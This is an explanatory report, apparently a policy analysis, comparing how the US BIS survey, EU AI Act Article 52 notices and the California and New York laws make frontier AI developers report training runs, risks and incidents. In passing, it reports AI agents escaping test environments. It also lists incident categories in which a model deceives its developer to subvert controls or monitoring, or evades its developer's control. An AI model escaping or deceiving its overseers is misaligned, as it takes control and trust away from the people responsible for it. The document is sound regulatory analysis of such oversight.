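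The associations' strongest objection concerned data security. A thief who obtained a company's full answers would have learned where its clusters were and how it guarded its weights, and BIS proposed to collect the notices by email. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in another email does not help if an intruder can read the whole mailbox. It recommended a secure portal and an isolated storage system with strict access controls. BIS had called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

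The associations also wanted BIS to state explicitly that the reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, under which the public can request government records. The Defense Production Act already prohibits publication of such information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. An explicit exemption would have reassured companies but would probably have added little legal protection.

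The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) wanted BIS to withdraw the rule. Besides raising legal objections, it warned of "ongoing and indefinite" reporting. That description was accurate for a company that kept training large models, but one that stopped would no longer have had to report after seven quarters.

Some groups concerned with AI risk thought the rule required too little reporting, or required it too late. Under a quarterly schedule, a developer that discovered a dangerous ability just after filing might not have to report it for three months. Palisade Research's *Response to DOC Proposed AI Reporting* recommended that developers report major improvements in capability within five days if they had imminent implications for national defence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* proposed extra reports on significant unexpected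 developments, with the regular schedule tied to the typical length of large training runs. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, recommended a confidential channel for employees and a registry of chips, both of which could have helped BIS find what a company had left out.

### The revocation and what remains of the filings

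President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The comment period on the BIS rule had ended 101 days earlier. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) later justified the revocation by claiming the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have finalized the rule. The rule would have added Executive Order 14110 to the legal authorities for BIS's industrial surveys, but the copy of the regulations on BIS's website does not list the order. This evidence is indirect, and the copy may be out of date, since it cites the Defense Production Act by an old numbering. But it is consistent with the order's revocation, which removed the instruction BIS had been carrying out.

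The revocation left in place the power to send surveys, which comes from the Act. A later administration could use section 705 to question AI developers again without a new law while the Act is in force. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension to 30 September 2026, with exceptions that do not include section 705, so using the survey power after that date would require another renewal.

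None of the companies' answers to the 2024 survey appears to be public. In July, Holmes (2024, *AI disclosures*) asked NIST for everything that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others had sent to Commerce under section 4.2, although BIS had conducted the survey. NIST replied with an attachment but is not known to have released any company's filing. The Act's ban on disclosure does not depend on the executive order, so it still protects the answers now that the order has been revoked.

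There is also no public account of how many companies answered, whether any reported a run that was still being planned, or how BIS or other officials used the information. The survey is therefore evidence that the government could get answers from AI developers within months of deciding to ask, but not that the answers were useful.

The voluntary scheme under President Trump's order of June 2026 has so far been no more open. An administration official said the framework for disclosures and reviews before release was complete by 1 August. That month, the advocacy group Protect Democracy (2026) filed a records request with Commerce for its text and the names of the participating companies.

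## The EU AI Act's notice to the Commission

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a model's provider to notify the Commission without being asked, whereas BIS sent its survey to companies it had already identified. Because the duty is in the Act, the Commission cannot revoke it as President Trump revoked the American order. But the notice contains much less than the American reports would have. It consists mainly of an estimate of training compute and an explanation of how the provider reached it. Information about the model's abilities, risks and safeguards is in other documents, which the AI Office usually receives later or has to request.

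### When the two weeks begin

The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at most, once its model crosses the compute threshold or the provider knows that it will. The Commission may add other criteria later.

Recital 112, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, gives the reasons for wanting notice before training ends. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, early notice lets the AI Office anticipate the model's arrival on the market and lets the provider start working with the office. The recital treats this notice as especially important for models that a developer plans to release as open source. The Commission can still order the developer to withdraw a model after people have downloaded the weights, but the downloaded copies stay in circulation.

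In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says providers should estimate a model's total compute before the large pre-training run starts, since they allocate compute before then. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, the provider should track its actual and expected compute for as long as the model exists, and notify the Commission if the total is going to cross the threshold. Tracking matters most when the estimate is just below the threshold. With the permitted error of 30 per cent, the true figure for an estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP could be 1.1 × 10^25.

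The company in the earlier example plans a 120-day run on 50,000 chips from 1 May. If it allocates the chips on 15 January, its EU notice is due by 29 January, 92 days before the start. If it decides only on 20 April, the notice is due by 4 May, three days into the run. BIS's proposed quarterly schedule would have given officials slightly more warning in the first case, but in the second they would have waited until 15 July. The EU deadline works better for late decisions because it runs from the date of the provider's knowledge rather than from fixed calendar dates.

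That is also its weak point, because the AI Office cannot see what a provider knows. The company could put off its formal estimate until 30 April, the last day the guidelines allow, and file on 14 May, more than a week after the run passed 10^25 FLOP. The words "without delay" count against this, and a contract for the chips would be good evidence that the company knew much sooner. But the office would first have to suspect a delay and obtain the contract.

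The duty also depends on the company's plans for Europe. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must notify the AI Office of models with systemic risk "to be placed on the EU market". A model that a company uses only internally can also count as placed on the market if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the Union. A company that trains a model only for its own research, or only for the American market, has a good argument that it does not have to notify. Article 52 does not make clear whether a later decision to launch the model in Europe would start the two-week deadline.

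A company could also dispute that the Act covers unfinished models at all. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, and a model in training might seem to qualify. The Commission's view that the Act does cover such models is stronger, because recital 112 refers expressly to what providers can know before training is complete. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

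### What the provider sends

The notice must include the information necessary to show that the model meets the condition, or will meet it. For the compute threshold, the European Commission asks in particular for

- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures;
- a description of the method, including any approximations where the provider lacks precise information.

For the planned model in the earlier example, the provider could report 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and show the multiplication. In the guidelines, the Commission does not ask when the run starts, where the chips are, how the provider protects the weights, or what the provider expects the model to be able to do. The phrase "in particular" leaves the Commission room to ask for more.

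One notice may also have to cover a model for a long time. If the provider later trains the model further with a huge amount of reinforcement learning, the Commission still treats the result as the same model, and the guidelines on notification do not require a new estimate. The AI Office might therefore get no notice of a large training run because the provider had reported an earlier one. This is a serious gap in a system meant to give early warning, because so much compute now goes into post-training.

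Providers first sent their notices by email. They must now use EU SEND, a platform that the European Commission describes as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of documents. American trade associations wanted a similarly secure channel from BIS. Providers also use EU SEND to request reassessment, report serious incidents and submit the main documents under the voluntary code of practice. Companies that have not signed the code submit their reports there too. A provider's authorised representative in the EU can file for it, but a foreign company needs to appoint one only before placing a model on the market, so it may have to send its first notice without one.

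The Commission has published technical instructions for EU SEND. The AI Office has also offered providers practical guidance on notifying, but it does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the office asks for anything beyond the guidelines.

### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

A provider that contests the classification in its notice will usually argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. It must prove this with evidence that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question.

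A provider that contests the classification tells the Commission far more than one that accepts it, so the AI Office may learn most, before training, about models that their makers consider unremarkable. The provider's submission should include actual or forecast benchmark results, such as a prediction from smaller models of the same design. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to add anything else that bears on the model's abilities, such as the number of weights, the amount of data and how the provider selected it, the training techniques, and the tools the model is likely to use.

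The Commission expects the standard for "the most advanced models" to rise as models improve, and it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a better chance of exemption today than it would have had in 2025. The Commission could exempt weaker models this way without raising the threshold, but its staff would have to examine each case. If Kumar and Manning's median projection is right, 165 models will be over the threshold by the end of 2028.

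The Commission considers that a capable model still poses systemic risks even if its provider has taken measures against misuse, so safeguards do not help a provider argue otherwise. It treats those measures as part of the provider's later duty to reduce the risks. The American order similarly included models with safeguards in its definition.

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of its decision and hear its reply. The provider can also see its file, except for other parties' confidential information, and the Commission must give reasons for its decision. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. The duties for models with systemic risk continue to apply while the Commission decides. If it rejects the arguments, those duties are treated as having applied since the model met the condition.

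If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments for an exemption, the provider is free of the extra duties from the day it learns of the decision. It must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the Commission relied on incomplete or misleading information. For example, if a provider won its exemption by forecasting mediocre test results and the finished model did far better, the provider would have to report this, and the Commission could reverse its decision.

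### Designation, reassessment and the missing list

The Commission may also designate a model below the compute threshold on its own initiative if the model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's size, benchmark performance and number of business users. The Commission may also act on a formal alert from its scientific panel, which has 60 experts according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In these cases, the provider's duties begin when it learns of the decision.

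If a provider fails to give a required notice, the Commission can designate the model for that reason alone. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under the Annex XIII criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission accepts that the standard for "most advanced" changes over time, but Article 52 offers reassessment only for models designated under those criteria, not for models that were notified because of their compute and that newer models have since surpassed.

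If a provider does not notify the Commission of a model, the Commission must find out about it some other way before it can designate it. Article 52 does not require reports on computing clusters like the American ones. In an open letter to EU leaders, the advocacy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the letter.

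There is some evidence that providers neglect their filings. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office wrote in August 2026 to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined its informal talks. All general-purpose models need this summary, so the companies may not have had any model above 10^25 FLOP. Still, they had failed for a year to meet a public requirement that is easy to check. A missing notice would be much harder to spot, because notices are confidential.

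Sixteen months after the duties took effect, the Commission does not appear to have published the list of models with systemic risk. Article 52 requires it to keep the list up to date while protecting trade secrets, but sets no deadline for the first version and does not specify what the list should contain beyond the models themselves. Even a complete list might leave out runs still in progress, because a model that will cross the threshold has not yet met the condition and its existence may be a trade secret. A list of released models would still let researchers and rival companies point out omissions, and would show how many models the Commission has designated or exempted.

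### The documents that carry the substance

Annex XI of the Act specifies the technical documentation that a provider must keep. The documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. For models with systemic risk, it also covers the provider's evaluations and adversarial tests. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from this requirement unless the model has systemic risk.

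The AI Office receives these documents only if it requests them. Under the transparency chapter of the code of practice, reproduced in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per luso dellIA per finalita generali* (2025), the office must state the legal basis and purpose of any request and ask only for items strictly necessary for its work at the time. This protects companies from speculative requests, but it also means that the office must already have a reason to ask.

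The two documents that providers send without a specific request come from the code's chapter on safety and security. One of them, the Safety and Security Framework, is a signatory's general plan for managing systemic risks. In it, the signatory defines levels of risk, explains which risks it considers acceptable, and sets out the precautions it would take at each level. It also estimates when it will have a model that reaches a higher risk level than any of its models so far. The AI Office can judge future risk better from this estimate than from a compute figure.

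The Framework must also identify who in the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. If the office has doubts about a planned model, it can therefore find out who is accountable for following the company's plan.

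The Safety and Security Model Report describes an individual model and how the company has used it or expects to use it. It also includes the results of the company's risk assessment and the reports of outside evaluators, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable.

| Document | When the AI Office receives it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Notice under Article 52 | Within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider knows that it will | Compute estimate and method |
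| Framework, from signatories of the code | Within five business days after the company confirms it; the company must do so no later than four weeks after the notice and two weeks before release | Levels of risk, planned precautions, responsibilities |
| Model Report, from signatories of the code | By the time of release in the EU | Tests, safeguards, reasons for release |
| Annex XI documentation | On request | Architecture, training, data, energy, tests |

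A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must explain the decision to release and any material changes in the risks. For its most capable models, a signatory must normally update the report at least every six months.

These deadlines leave a long gap between the Framework and the Model Report. The company that notifies on 29 January must confirm its Framework by 26 February, unless it already has one from an earlier model. Its run ends in late August. If it releases the model three months later, the Model Report arrives in late November, nine months after the Framework deadline. In between, the code requires the company to run lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as a given amount of compute, but does not require it to submit each result as it comes.

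The Commission hopes to fill the gap with informal contact. Its guidelines encourage companies to cooperate closely with the AI Office during training, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues the office's first tool of choice. Officials may well learn more from these talks than from the notice, but the talks depend on the company's willingness to take part and leave no public record.

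The notices have not given the Commission a full view of models under test. After agents escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in November 2026 that both companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, which a filing deadline cannot fix.

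### Who signed the code, and what the others must show

The code is voluntary, and the Commission has confirmed that providers can use it to demonstrate compliance, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, and the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. PPC Land reported in July 2025 that Meta would not sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter that summer, and the first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer.

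Signing the code does not affect the duty to notify, which comes from Article 52 and applies to every provider with a model above the threshold. The code helps a provider show that it meets the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which concern documentation and risk management.

Companies that have not signed the code must show by other adequate means that they comply with the Act. The European Commission expects them to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures one by one. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the office will understand less about how they work. A company that opts out of some chapters, as xAI did with two, must show compliance in the same way on the subjects those chapters cover.

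Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, concluded from the AI Office's requests of August 2026 that it now expects providers to have signed the code or to match all three chapters in another way (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the guidelines set no dates for reports from non-signatories. A signatory has to deliver a Framework and a Model Report by fixed deadlines, while the office may have to ask a non-signatory for the equivalent. The office could therefore know least about models from companies that have refused to cooperate.

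For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith.

### Models from before August 2025

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission makes some other allowances for them. They need not retrain these models, or make them unlearn data, where this is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. If a provider can no longer establish what data it used, it must disclose and justify this in its copyright policy and its public summary of the training data.

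The extra time depends on when the model reached the market, not on when its training began. A company that had trained, was training or was planning to train a model above the threshold on 2 August 2025, and meant to release it in the EU after that date, was expected to notify by 16 August. The Commission could not yet fine a company that missed this date. The number of notices the Commission received is not public.

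The Commission defines a model broadly, so the transition's later deadline also covers whatever the provider builds on an old model's pre-training run. If a company released a model in June 2025 and releases a much stronger version in 2026 after further reinforcement learning, it can argue that the new version is still the old model and that its notice can wait until August 2027.

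## California's and New York's filings

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to tell the state that it is planning or has begun a training run. California's portal for developers accepts only the two kinds of report listed in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*: reports of critical safety incidents and periodic summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York will collect the same two, plus a registration statement about the company. Developers publish everything else on their own websites and need not publish anything about a particular model until they release it.

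The EU notice covers one model and contains little besides its compute. The state filings can describe in some detail how a company manages risk, but an official could not learn from them when the company's next training run will start or how large it will be.

New York's March 2026 amendment replaced the entire article that Governor Hochul had signed the previous December, so older accounts of the RAISE Act can be wrong on important points. For instance, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the amendment introduced the $500 million revenue threshold.

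### The published framework

Large frontier developers must write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on their websites and comply with it. It is a company's general plan for managing catastrophic risk, much like the Framework under the EU's code of practice. The New York State Senate's text lists the same ten subjects as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the California bill from shortly before it passed. The company must describe

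- how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses models against them;
- the mitigations it applies in response to those assessments;
- how it reviews assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively within the company;
- its use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
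- how it updates the framework, and when it considers a model modified enough to need a new transparency report;
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models against theft and tampering;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- the internal governance that ensures staff carry all this out;
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

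The two states' frameworks are nearly identical, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical. California asks how a developer "approaches" the ten subjects, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The California committee wrote that the bill prescribes no standards and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer in California might therefore be able to comply by writing that it uses no outside assessors. That answer would be harder to defend in New York, but the difference may never matter, because a company can write one framework for both states using the stricter wording.

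The items on unreleased weights and internal use relate most directly to training. Under the executive order, companies had to report the security measures for their current and planned training runs. A framework instead describes the company's practice across all its models. The company may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Neither law requires it to send that text to the state.

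The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A company could therefore relax a safety threshold and work under the new one for up to 30 days before disclosing the change.

### The transparency report

The second publication, the transparency report, covers a single model. Developers must publish it by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, and large developers must include four additional summaries.

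| Field | Who must include it |
|---|---|
| The developer's website | Every frontier developer |
| A way for a person to contact the developer | Every frontier developer |
| Release date | Every frontier developer |
| Languages the model supports | Every frontier developer |
| Kinds of output, such as text or images | Every frontier developer |
| Intended uses | Every frontier developer |
| General restrictions or conditions on use | Every frontier developer |
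| Summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments made under the framework | Large frontier developers |
| Summary of their results | Large frontier developers |
| Summary of how far outside evaluators took part | Large frontier developers |
| Summary of other steps taken under the framework | Large frontier developers |

A company below the revenue threshold can meet these requirements with little more than a product announcement. The useful part of a large developer's disclosure is the summary of test results. A company that already publishes a system card (a long technical document about a model's abilities and safety tests) can put the required information there.

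The report does not have to state when or where the developer trained the model, or how much compute the training used, although compute determines whether the law applies to the model. If a company releases a powerful model without a transparency report, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the company broke the law or used fewer than 10^26 operations to train the model.

The developer also has some control over when a new report is due, because its own framework defines which modifications are substantial. For example, a company might use another 5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning on a model it has already released. If the added compute exceeds a limit set in its framework, the company must publish a new report with the updated model. If the framework's criteria cover only test results, and those hardly change, the public may never learn about the extra training.

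### Summaries of risk from internal use

The final laws of both states require large developers to send officials, in confidence, a summary of "any assessment" they have made of the risk from internal use. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the assessments public, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

If a developer made no assessment during the period, on a literal reading it has nothing to summarise or send. Neither law specifies how often a developer must assess this risk or what an assessment must cover. "Any" could also mean "every", in which case a developer that made three assessments must summarise all three, including one with unwelcome results. That is probably the better reading, but it still doesn't require the developer to make an assessment.

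The framework closes part of this gap. The company must describe in it how it assesses the risk from internal use, and must comply with what it wrote. If the company commits to an assessment before each new model is used internally, skipping one is a violation. But the company writes the framework, and it could commit to an assessment only once a year, or only for models that pass a threshold it chooses. Officials would also have trouble detecting a violation, because they would receive nothing whether a company skipped a promised assessment or had none due.

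A nil return, a signed statement that the company made no assessment in the period, would help here. In 2024, BIS similarly proposed that companies that had stopped large-scale training confirm this every quarter. Neither state law requires a nil return.

Both laws list four items that an incident report must contain, including the date and whether the incident involved internal use, but neither specifies what a summary must contain. This apparently lets a developer cover all its models in one general account without naming any of them.

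A summary might occasionally reveal a run in progress. A company can use an intermediate version of a model on its own code while still training it. If training that version took more than 10^26 operations, and the company has assessed the risk of using it, the summary is due even though the run is unfinished. Officials would learn of the run because the company chose to use the model early and assess it, and they might learn only that such a model exists.

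Both states restrict access to the summaries. California's statute, as reproduced on the legal database CounselStack, limits access to staff with a "specific need to know" and exempts the summaries from the public-records law. New York's drafters seem to have copied this exemption without adjusting it. California's exemption refers to the section that contains the duty to send summaries, but New York's refers to section 1421, on publications, when the duty is in section 1422. Someone seeking the summaries could argue that the exemption does not cover them. A court would probably reject that argument, because section 1422 requires the office to set up a confidential channel.

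### Two ways of setting the schedule

Developers in both states submit a summary every three months by default, but both states allow another "reasonable" schedule. In California, the developer sets that schedule itself and informs Cal OES in writing. Cal OES quotes this rule on its page for developers and gives no due dates of its own. A developer in New York can request a different schedule but needs the office's agreement.

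If a developer in California chose to report every six months, Cal OES could not refuse. The state would have to show that the schedule was unreasonable, and the law gives no guidance on what counts as unreasonable. Six months is longer than the 120-day run in the earlier example, so the developer could train a model, use it internally and release it between two summaries.

The National Law Review reports that New York's current guidance sets a deadline of 30 days after each quarter ends, so summaries for the first quarter of 2027 are due by 30 April. An assessment completed on 2 January can therefore take 118 days to reach the state. That is slow for a warning about a model already in use, but DIGIT will know when to expect a filing and can ask about a missing one. A company that operates in both states could simplify its work by following New York's schedule in California too.

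### New York's register of developers

New York's registration takes the form of a disclosure statement, which a large frontier developer must have on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must give

- the company's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- its main owners;
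- a first, second and third contact person, who answer enquiries from officials.

The ownership rules are much stricter for private companies. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who holds a stake of at least 5 per cent or held one at any time in the preceding five years. If the owner or ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement must list only holders of 50 per cent or more, so a developer inside a publicly traded group may have to name only its parent.

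The company must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the frontier model changes or the information changes materially. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The act excludes contact details from the list but not owners' names, so the office may be able to publish those names too.

None of these items concerns a model. Even when the sale of a model triggers the renewal, the act does not require the company to say which model it sold. The details would help an official reach a company quickly or find out who controls it, but they don't show what the company is training.

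A company's first appearance on the list could be more informative. Suppose a large retailer whose revenue is already above the threshold decides to train its first frontier model in New York. It becomes a large frontier developer when it starts the run, and it may not develop the model without a statement on file. It would therefore have to file at about the time the run begins, and DIGIT could guess that a run was starting. Once a company is on the list, its statement covers any number of further runs until it expires.

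The rule on development applies only if some of the work takes place in New York. If a company trains a model in Texas and manages the work from San Francisco, the model may be outside the act until its release in New York. If engineers in the company's Manhattan office contribute, the company is probably developing the model partly in the state. The National Law Review advises companies to record their New York connections along with their compute estimates and revenue, which suggests that some will find it difficult to tell whether the rule applies to them.

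The department must charge developers "pro rata" for the costs of administering the act, but the act does not specify whether their shares depend on revenue, compute or the number of companies. Finance.ua reports that the state budget provides $10.4 million for implementation. If DIGIT recovered that amount from ten developers in equal shares, each would pay about $1 million, a small sum for companies with revenue above $500 million.

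### DIGIT and its power to add duties

The RAISE Act requires an office within the Department of Financial Services but does not name it. Hochul named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) and gave it a wider task than the act does. A statement from her office, *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium* (EIN Presswire), describes DIGIT as a central body for digital safety that will deal with large frontier developers first.

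The office is very new. In September 2026, Governor Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act. He was DIGIT's first full-time hire, according to WRFA, a local radio station. Staff from the Department of Financial Services had already been working on the act, and Hochul promised more full-time staff within months. The registration portal opened on 10 November, seven weeks before the deadline for companies to register.

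A new research centre at Binghamton University, with 55 million dollars in donations and capital, will help DIGIT. The Paypers reports that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies have "submitted". But the act only requires companies to publish their frameworks, so reviewers will normally have to work from the public version, including any redactions. DIGIT could make a rule requiring companies to send it their frameworks, which the act gives as an example of a duty it might add.

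The rulemaking power is the part of New York's law that could matter most for training runs. Section 1429 authorises the office to adopt rules to implement the act as needed. The office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they will facilitate safety and transparency in keeping with the act's purpose. The section's examples of such requirements are transmitting frameworks, providing information after a critical safety incident, and "sharing plans and protocols".

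It is uncertain whether DIGIT could use this power to require notice of training runs. The examples are expressly not exhaustive, and the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing a model as well as from using and releasing it. The office can also decide what the disclosure statement must contain. It could plausibly use these powers to ask each company to list the runs above 10^26 operations that it plans for the next two years.

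A developer opposing such a rule would also have reasonable arguments. The legislature listed the filings individually and did not include training runs. None of its examples resembles advance notice of a run, and under the text, the office may "consider" additional requirements, which is weaker than a plain power to impose them. A modest rule, such as one requiring a nil return or the transmission of unredacted frameworks, would be much safer in court. DIGIT does not appear to have proposed a rule on training runs, though Hochul said in September that she would explore ways to build on the act.

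Cal OES has much less freedom to make rules. The law's reporting section, as published on CounselStack, authorises only regulations that let developers meet a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. A duty to report training runs in California would therefore almost certainly need a new statute.

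### Illinois and its audits

The main addition in Illinois's SB 315, according to The Paypers and Infobae, is independent audits of developers' compliance. California's legislature had considered audits from 2030 onwards but dropped them from SB 53. An auditor can compare a company's promises with its internal records, which an agency reading published frameworks and short summaries cannot do. For instance, an auditor might find that a company had skipped an internal-use assessment that its framework promised. Audits would make the other filings more reliable, but they would not by themselves give the state advance notice of a training run.

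### The federal effort to override state laws

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the California or New York law, though the Trump administration has been trying to displace state AI laws for a year. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. The Justice Department created the task force in January, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), the White House asked Congress for legislation, arguing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". Neither the order nor the request to Congress can repeal a state law. Broadband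 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a court ruling on the administration's legal theories as still to come.

Congress could override the state laws, but it has moved away from doing so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported in June that a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, was narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group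 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those subjects cover most of what California and New York collect, although New York's registration does not clearly fall under any of them.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, which would leave more protective state laws in force. That could preserve much of both states' regimes, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective when, for example, one requires registration and the other requires audits. Trahan has not published the full text. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

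## Incident reports

California and New York receive no notice of training runs, so they depend on developers to tell them when a model has done something dangerous. Developers must file an incident report whenever an incident occurs, even during a training run, unlike the periodic summaries and the transparency reports. It is also the only filing that smaller frontier developers must send to either state, because the duty applies regardless of revenue. The legislature argued in the findings of the New York State Senate's bill that these reports let the government monitor effectively whether models develop capabilities that may threaten the public. But it defined a reportable incident so narrowly that such capabilities could emerge without a report.

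### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 and the RAISE Act share a definition. A developer must report when

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm results from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
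- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three kinds require harm that has already happened. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model and nobody got hurt, the developer would have nothing to report. If the stolen model contributed to a death a year later, the developer would have to report the theft then, long after a warning could have helped.

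The second kind depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which AGORA reproduces for California and which New York copied. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
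- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The natural reading is that a risk materialises when the feared outcome occurs. The second kind would then require more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, not counting a fall in a company's share price. State lawyers could argue that a smaller harm of the same type also results from the risk. But a minor automated cyberattack would then be reportable, which fits badly with the strict limits on the other three kinds.

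Only the fourth kind can arise without any harm.

All four kinds of incident can involve an unreleased model, but only once its training has passed 10^26 operations. In the earlier example of a 120-day run, the run passes that threshold after about 58 days, so an incident on day 40 may not have to be reported. According to the text on CounselStack, California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models below the threshold. New York's act does not include a sentence encouraging such reports.

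### The report and its deadlines

Both states ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. They do not ask for the model's name, the cause, or what the developer has done to prevent a recurrence. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to. Members of the public can also report incidents.

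| Rule | Event | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to believe so reasonably |
| Both state laws | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk |
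| EU AI Act | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days | The same |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | The same |

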